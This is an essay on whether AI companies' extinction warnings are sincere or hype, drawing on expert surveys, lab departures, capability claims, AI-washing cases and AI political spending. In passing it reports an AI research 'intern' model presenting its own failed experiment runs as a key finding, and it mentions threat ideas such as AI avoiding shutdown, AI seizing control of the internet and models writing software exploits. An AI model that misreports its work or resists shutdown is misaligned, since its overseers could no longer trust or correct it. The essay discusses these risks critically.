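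Bad dissent does the most damage where people have lost trust in scientists. Furman recounts how Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, suspected mainstream AIDS scientists of racism and turned to the dissenters, which led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. For this reason Intemann and de Melo-Martin (2018), in *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, would rather give people good grounds to trust scientists than target the dissenters. Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous, and that targeting it is sometimes the best option available.

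Critics can usually challenge dissent without guessing at motives. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* attributes the harm to skewed science and its effective spread to the public, and treats the agenda behind them as secondary. Baum's companion paper takes a similar approach in correcting the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AI with general intelligence. Baum pointed to the survey that had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's own university, and accepted that Pinker might not have known about them.

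## The view that the warnings are sincere

AI executives may say that their products could kill everyone because they believe it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued for this in October 2026, in reply to people who called the warnings advertising, a distraction or a bid for regulatory capture. He rejected all of these theories on the grounds that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties, that the executives were worried before they had companies, and that the warnings would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot.

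### What researchers outside the companies believe

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a 2024 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. It covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

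These answers depend on the question's wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the survey's 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That round had 2,778 participants and used nearly the same method. Each participant received one of three versions of the question at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median answer in 2023 |
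|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The median chance of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for advances in AI generally, which is inconsistent because losing control is only one way those advances could cause extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of participants in 2023 gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question. Alexander doesn't say which question his "more than half" comes from. The figure could mean that researchers became more worried between 2023 and 2024, or only that he picked the question that gets the highest answers.

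A bigger change in wording might affect the answers far more. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the usual question. AI Impacts says that, as far as it knows, nobody has repeated this result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers.

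About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. If worried people were much more likely to answer, the survey could badly overstate concern. In the most extreme case, half of those who answered would put the risk at 10% or more and nobody who ignored the survey would, so the true share would be about 7.5%. This is very unlikely, because the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The most persuasive evidence comes from participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to join in order to spread alarm, and their median was also 5%.

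By contrast, a survey that did attract worried people, taken among the audience at a Harvard event on AI and extinction, found a median answer of about 50% to a similar question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%, which does not support the idea that only people with something to sell are worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the groups more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied (10%). They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for four of the statements.

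| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, the opposite of what the advertising theory would suggest. But there were fewer than twenty of them, and they were industry engineers and researchers in general, not specifically employees of frontier labs. The safety researchers differed much more from the other groups, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety.

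People inside the frontier labs seem to expect more dramatic change than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to this automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Most of those with little concern about the risk were academics.

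This counts against Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as" worried. Some of the sceptics interviewed also pointed out that labs answer to investors, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. But academics have incentives too, so their doubts are not a perfectly neutral standard for judging the labs' fears. One lab researcher recalled that people in academia felt they couldn't discuss the subject without risking their funding, and a PhD student feared being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, traces this caution to the field's history of broken promises.

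Members of the public, who have no careers in AI to protect, are more worried than the experts. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 AI risks. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and existential risks in particular as more likely. The researchers could not tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts were playing down risks they might be causing. The expert sample is also weak, because only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts contacted took part.

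Alexander's other outsiders are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for developing deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Alexander quotes him as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives his estimate as 10–20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Bengio, who never worked for a major AI company, gave a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023. Both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023). LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, puts the chance below 0.01%.

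Hinton is more a former insider than an outsider, and both men may be inclined to see their life's work as momentous. But neither needed to warn anyone to sell a product. Their warnings are good evidence that a well-informed person can fear AI without being paid to.

### Warnings older than the companies

Alexander's second argument depends on dates. In October 2013 Dario Amodei took part in a discussion of strategy, with a 62-page record, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of superintelligence. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. By July 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI, and he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first. He hoped they could be made to cooperate, and he proposed much the same thing in 2026 as the head of one of those companies.

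Elon Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014, nine years before he founded his own AI company, xAI. Altman published his blog post on the threat to humanity's survival in February 2015. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he explained that a machine might wipe out humanity without hating anyone, by using resources that people need while pursuing some other goal.

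These dates make it very unlikely that the executives invented the danger to promote a chatbot. The evidence is strongest for Amodei, who had nothing to sell in 2013. It is weaker for Altman, who co-founded OpenAI ten months after his blog post and may already have had something like it in mind. His private emails from that year are better evidence of his plans than the post. A person can also start out sincere and later find the same message useful.

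The executives' later statements are more awkward for Alexander. Garrison Lovely observed in 2024 that Altman and Amodei both sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. That October, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". It is hard to see how the evidence would have made them more cheerful then, since AI was improving quickly and nobody had solved alignment. They may have been reassured that chatbots mostly followed instructions, but the outside pressure that Lovely blamed seems at least as likely an explanation.

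The warnings became more severe again in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports his warning that AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six months to a year. Days later, Musk said that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them".

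This time there was new evidence to explain the change. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, notes that the call for a slower pace followed several months of hacking incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The companies were also bigger than in 2024 and had more to lose from frightening people. If growth alone made executives optimistic, they should have sounded more optimistic than they did then.

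Their beliefs probably changed less than their willingness to voice them. If so, their optimism in 2024 is weak evidence that they had stopped worrying, and their alarm in 2026 is only moderate evidence that they had become much more worried.

In 2026, the concern also extended well beyond the chief executives. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. An organised deception would have to include a great many of these people. But most of them presumably own shares in their employers, and their request was fairly mild. They asked for US government support for developing the tools to slow AI down, rather than an actual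 slowdown.

### Whether the plot would be foolish

A company that tells people its product might kill them risks having it banned. Alexander thinks no sensible executive would do this to make money. The public was receptive. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

Warnings about AI risk could be expensive for the company that issues them. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, when it raised $30 billion in a funding round. If a campaign of warnings added one percentage point to the chance of a ban that would destroy the company, its expected cost would be roughly $3.8 billion, or about an eighth of the amount raised in that round. The warnings would have to bring in more than $3.8 billion to be worthwhile.

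Critics can reply that the companies expect mild rules rather than bans, and that a company gives up little by calling for a slowdown it doesn't think will happen. Legum calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless". Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, and the leading companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Legum saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thought that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

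This reply weakens Alexander's argument, since it shows how an insincere company might judge the risk acceptable. But it explains only why a warning might do the company little harm. The company would still need to gain something from it, and critics have found that gain the hardest part to document. An executive who counted on mild rules would also have to trust politicians to be satisfied with better audits after hearing that AI could end the world.

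A plan's foolishness also doesn't prove that nobody followed it. Cigarette makers published pledges to the public in 1954, and half a century later the US government used those pledges against them in a racketeering trial. Executives can misjudge where a campaign will lead, especially if it works well for the first few years. Alexander's third argument is therefore the weakest of the three, though it shifts some of the burden of proof onto those who allege a plot.

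### People who left and kept warning

Former employees who still warn about AI are harder to accuse of advertising it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a nonprofit to warn about AI, and Alexander reports that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

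Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) describes him as a researcher in pre-training, the first stage of building a model, so his job was to make AI more capable rather than to study its risks. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes him accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars.

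People who resign in public can gain attention, admiration and sometimes a new career, so these departures weren't pure sacrifice. People who leave with a warning are also likely to be the most worried, and someone who quits because they think the danger is exaggerated is less likely to make the news. But millions of dollars is a lot to give up for attention, so it is reasonable to conclude that Kokotajlo and Coxon meant what they said.

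The sincerity of former employees is only indirect evidence about the executives they left behind. Coxon's testimony is the most useful, because his resignation post attacked the people building AI and still vouched for their sincerity. However, he accused them of gambling, which is more damning if they know the risks, so he wasn't quite a neutral witness to their beliefs.

The response inside Anthropic also fits sincerity better than marketing. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment work at the company, publicly gave that estimate. Chen adds that Hubinger said Anthropic had "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An advertisement might call a product dangerously powerful, but it would be unlikely to add that the manufacturer doesn't know how to make it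 safe.

### Why worried people run the labs

One explanation is that the executives are sincere, but money helped determine who became an executive. People who thought in 2013 that AI would amount to little did not start companies to build superhuman machines, and few investors would have given them billions of dollars if they had. The people who now run frontier labs come from the small group who thought AI would change everything, and someone who expects a technology to be that powerful is also more likely to think it could be catastrophic.

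The same selection applies to staff. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the frontier labs, where they discuss these ideas with coworkers and their leaders encourage them to do so. One lab researcher thought people inside the labs were more convinced mainly because they had watched AI improve firsthand and seen earlier objections turn out to be false.

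Selection can make an industry sound as if it is exaggerating on purpose even when nobody in it is lying. The funding effect in tobacco research may have arisen partly in the same way. Selection also makes agreement within a lab weaker evidence than it seems. If a company mostly hires people who expect superintelligence, its employees' worries are not independent judgements.

### "It is dangerous, so we should build it first"

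A sincere belief can still be bent by interest, and the place to look for this is in what people conclude from the danger. The reasoning behind several frontier labs goes roughly like this:

1. Superhuman AI could be catastrophic.
2. Somebody will build it soon, whatever we do.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. Therefore we should build it first.

A lab's founders gain little from exaggerating the first step. The second and third steps suit them much better because they turn a reason to stop into a reason to raise money. People are poor judges of their own carefulness. Amodei, who warned of an arms race in 2017 and led a faction at OpenAI that wanted more caution, later left to co-found one of its main competitors. Musk helped to found OpenAI and later started xAI. Each new lab could claim to be safer than the existing ones, but they can't all be the most careful, and each has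 added to the competition.

Alexander (2026) himself defends a version of this reasoning in *Against SURA*. He prefers a global pause but wants a backup plan in case governments fail to agree on one. Under that plan, companies that take alignment seriously would stay ahead of those that don't. Near the end of the race, they would stop and use their lead for safety research, releasing superintelligence only at the last moment before a reckless rival catches up. He calls this plan dangerous. He opposes what he labels SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the idea that such companies and their employees have a duty to quit the race whatever everyone else does.

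Some of Scott Alexander's sharpest critics share his fear of AI. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and should tell others to stop too. He accepts that there could be an exception, but thinks it would need a very good reason. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who has admired Alexander since his teens, compares the backup plan with an openly nationalist call to win the AI race. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he finds that the two differ greatly in tone but give almost the same practical advice, which is to accelerate because "we are the good guys".

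The plan may still be right. If a reckless company really were about to build superintelligence, a careful one with a six-month lead might be the best hope available. But the argument would be equally attractive to someone who wanted to get rich with a clear conscience, and that person might not notice that this was why they believed it. A lab's claim that it must stay in the lead therefore deserves more scepticism from outsiders than its claim that AI is dangerous.

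### Sincere people can be wrong

The Air Force officers who warned of a missile gap in the 1950s may well have believed in it, but there was no gap. Sincerity removes one reason to dismiss a warning, but it is little evidence that the danger is real. Experts' estimates don't settle the matter either. The individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). AI Impacts concedes that experts who disagree this much must be fairly inaccurate on average, and recommends treating its survey's numbers as rough estimates.

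Knowledge of the arguments may explain some of the disagreement. Field found that the least worried people in his survey knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Understanding the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. Field gave his respondents short passages to read, partly to see whether arguments changed their minds. This is a better way to separate the two explanations than comparing people who have already chosen what to read.

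## Whether companies' claims about capability have held up

People who accuse AI companies of hype, whether in boasts or warnings, are saying that AI systems are weaker than the companies claim. That accusation is easier to check than an executive's sincerity, because many claims include a date and a number. Frontier labs have made some false and embarrassing claims about their models, but people who expected little from AI have made mistakes at least as large.

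### Claims that failed

The best-known recent claim to fail was about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom lists on his website as solved or open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that in October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke posted about GPT-5's success with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). On his site "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. According to The Decoder, the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

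Sellke's wording was accurate and Weil's was not, so Weil may have misread his colleague. Lying would also have been foolish, because Bloom could expose it at once. But Weil could have asked Bloom before making the claim public, and people probably check good news about their own product less carefully than bad news.

Other failures involved demonstrations and test scores. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's drawings and hand gestures and discuss them aloud in real time. Google had given the model still images and written prompts. A year later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, measured a score of about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025.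 The higher score was probably genuine, but OpenAI had obtained it with more computing power and a different version of o3, which customers could not buy.

Companies have also missed their own dates. OpenAI demonstrated a new voice assistant in May 2024, promised it to some paying customers within weeks, and did not give it to all of them until September. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. His forecast had not been limited to those companies, and programmers elsewhere were still writing far more than a tenth of their own code.

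Each of these errors made the company responsible look better. Either deliberate exaggeration or honest enthusiasm would produce this pattern. One exception is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 as a modest research preview. Its popularity surprised the staff.

### "AI washing"

US regulators have punished a cruder kind of capability hype they call AI washing, in which companies make false or exaggerated claims about the AI in their products. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) settled charges against two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after telling clients that its AI learned from their data to predict which companies were about to succeed, though it had no such system. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. In April 2025 the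 SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, the SEC alleges that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases without human involvement, and that he knew this was untrue.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, has brought similar cases. DoNotPay promised a chatbot that could stand in for a lawyer, but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed in September 2024 to pay $193,000. In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI over false promises to people who bought its business opportunities. The judgment was $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because the operators could not pay.

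Lawyers disagree about whether the FTC is still bringing cases over AI. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes the agency as having largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen AI-washing cases that the agency started in 2025. Later events fit the second account better, since the FTC settled with Growth Cave in January 2026 (DLA Piper, *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"*, 2026) and reached another settlement in August.

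The August settlement is the most interesting one for the debate about AI risk. Cox Media Group and two other firms had offered advertisers a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to find customers by listening to conversations near their devices. The FTC (2026) alleged that the firms had misled the advertisers who bought the service, and the firms must pay $930,000 in total. In this rare case, a regulator accused companies of selling a frightening capability they did not have, which is roughly what critics say frontier labs do. However, these firms pitched the service to advertisers, whereas AI executives warn everybody.

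None of these firms was a frontier lab. Most were small businesses using the prestige of AI, and several apparently had little or none of the technology they were selling, so their cases are poor evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. The lack of a similar case against a frontier lab is also only weak evidence that the labs are honest. Fleischaker advises companies that they need current proof for claims about what a product does now, but that statements about future plans may carry a different legal risk. Frontier labs' boldest claims are mostly about the future, so regulators have less to check.

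### Doubts that failed

In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (October 2025), the columnist Parmy Olson took the Erdős episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". This was a reasonable reading of one blunder, but it soon looked less convincing. Within three months, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system called Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 728, for which nobody has found an earlier solution.

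By November 2026 OpenAI's AI had proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, in a written proof of 1,147 pages. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI also affirmed the version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Weil's claim about GPT-5 was false, but a similar claim about its successors would understate what they can do.

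Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, have become too easy for the best models just as fast. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The table compares some low forecasts with two high ones.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
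| April 2019 | Elon Musk: Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Too high. It had none |
| August 2021 | Professional forecasters: by June 2022 the best model will score 12.7% on MATH, a set of school competition problems | Too low. The best score was 50.3% |
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun: a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", will never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Too low. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year |
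| 2022 | Forecasting tournament: the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 is 2.3% (skilled forecasters) or 8.6% (subject experts) | Too low. Two companies' models did so in July 2025 |
| January 2023 | The economist Bryan Caplan bets that no AI will reliably earn A grades on his exams before 2029 | Too low. GPT-4 earned its first A within three months |
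| November 2024 | The mathematician Terence Tao: the hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for "several years at least" | Too low. Astra nearly exhausted them in under two years |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Too high, except perhaps at a few companies |

Anyone could rig a list like this by choosing the most striking errors, so it can't show how often either side is wrong. The tournament deserves the most weight because its organisers fixed the questions before anybody knew the answers. Most people who guessed too low had nothing to gain by it. They were experts extrapolating from the weak models of their time, and nobody accuses Tao of manufacturing doubt. Executives who guessed too high deserve the same presumption of good faith until there is evidence against them.

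### High scores and ordinary work

A model can score very well on a benchmark and still do a job poorly. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that the intern had arrived. But OpenAI was judging its own work, and nobody had defined "research intern" precisely enough for outsiders to check the claim.

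*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an outside test in which Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own daily work and graded them against the standard it applies to its staff. One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed those models so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human intern might do the same, so this doesn't refute Pachocki's claim, but it suggests how much supervision his AI intern would need.

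Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test that covered six models and 11 tasks. The two leaders, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the job. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgement.

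Newer models did not close the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Even the two models ranked highest on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, fell short, so a high rank did not guarantee acceptable work.

Epoch's test probably makes AI look somewhat worse than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always consist of tasks they can't do yet. Epoch's test also covers the work of only one small research group. The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields, such as law and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though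 they thought the model was bad at software engineering.

AI agents scored much lower on an earlier test, the Remote Labor Index, which gave them 240 real freelance projects. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. One of the index's researchers told The Washington Post (2026) that current models were "not close" to automating real jobs. The models tested in October 2025 are now more than a year old, so their results are weak evidence about today's models. Still, both tests suggest that companies can truthfully report record scores and leave customers expecting too much.

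### Two models "too dangerous to release"

Companies have twice attracted worldwide attention by holding back a language model as dangerous. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing fairly convincingly for several paragraphs. It published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, while it and its partners looked for misuse. OpenAI described the delay more mildly than the headlines did, calling it an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

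By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had found that misuse was possible. Readers thought the full model's articles fairly credible, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to write extremist propaganda. But two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, and no surge in fake news followed. The best demonstration of harm came from Max Weiss, a Harvard student who used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme and sent them to a US government website. They made up more than half of the comments received before he withdrew them.

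OpenAI was wrong about how soon the harm would come, though less wrong about its nature. By 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard had counted more than a thousand unreliable news websites written largely by AI. Their owners mostly used newer and much better models than GPT-2.

Anthropic had better evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in free use, so that they could fix their software first. Some people suspected a stunt. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes someone who had not yet read all of Anthropic's material but thought it "smells overhyped",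 partly because outsiders could not test the model. Wiblin had made an alarming video about Mythos, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks that required many steps. In one simulation, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once. But AISI could not tell whether Mythos was a threat to well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

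Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most thorough check. Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. Epoch AI examined the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy for both models that the scores could hardly differ.

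The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers. But Project Glasswing had paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. The best comparison comes from curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was probably better at judging which flaws mattered and raised fewer false alarms overall, which saves people time, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain.

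Half of Anthropic's claim has therefore held up well, and the other half was plausible but unproven in June. Later evidence makes the exploit-writing half look more serious. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. Anthropic's restrictions gave software makers a few months' head start, and it would be unfair to call the warning hype just because no disaster happened while they were using it.

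Neither case shows whether the company was sincere or cynical. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was premature, but the company had already said in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less. But a month after the announcement, it created a new company to attract investors, and the publicity probably helped. Anthropic's warning was largely accurate, and it was also an advertisement to large businesses that Anthropic had the best hacking model in the world.

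Showing deceit would require evidence that a company knew its claim was false when it made it. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October, after a series of safety incidents, the FTC sent both companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for marketing materials and internal documents. The subpoenas give the FTC a chance to look for such evidence, but the investigation has not yet produced any findings.

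## Political money for and against AI regulation

US law makes many political donors disclose what they give. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to groups trying to influence how the government regulates AI. The records show what kinds of rules these donors would pay to get or avoid, but not what they believe about the danger of AI.

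### Two rival networks

The larger network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this approach to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built a huge fund to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and reward allies in both parties.

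Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The Brockmans gave as individuals, though news reports often call the group OpenAI's network.

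Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei has personally given the network $1 million. Each network has one super PAC for each party and a dark-money group, which is a nonprofit that spends on politics without naming its donors. The figures in the table come mainly from Koltai's Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), from Stan, and from two Axios reports, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

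| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Dark-money group | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Money raised | $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; over $140 million with affiliates by April 2026 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
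| Money passed to the two party super PACs | About $40 million | About $28 million |
| Money left after the election | Just over $20 million | Unknown |

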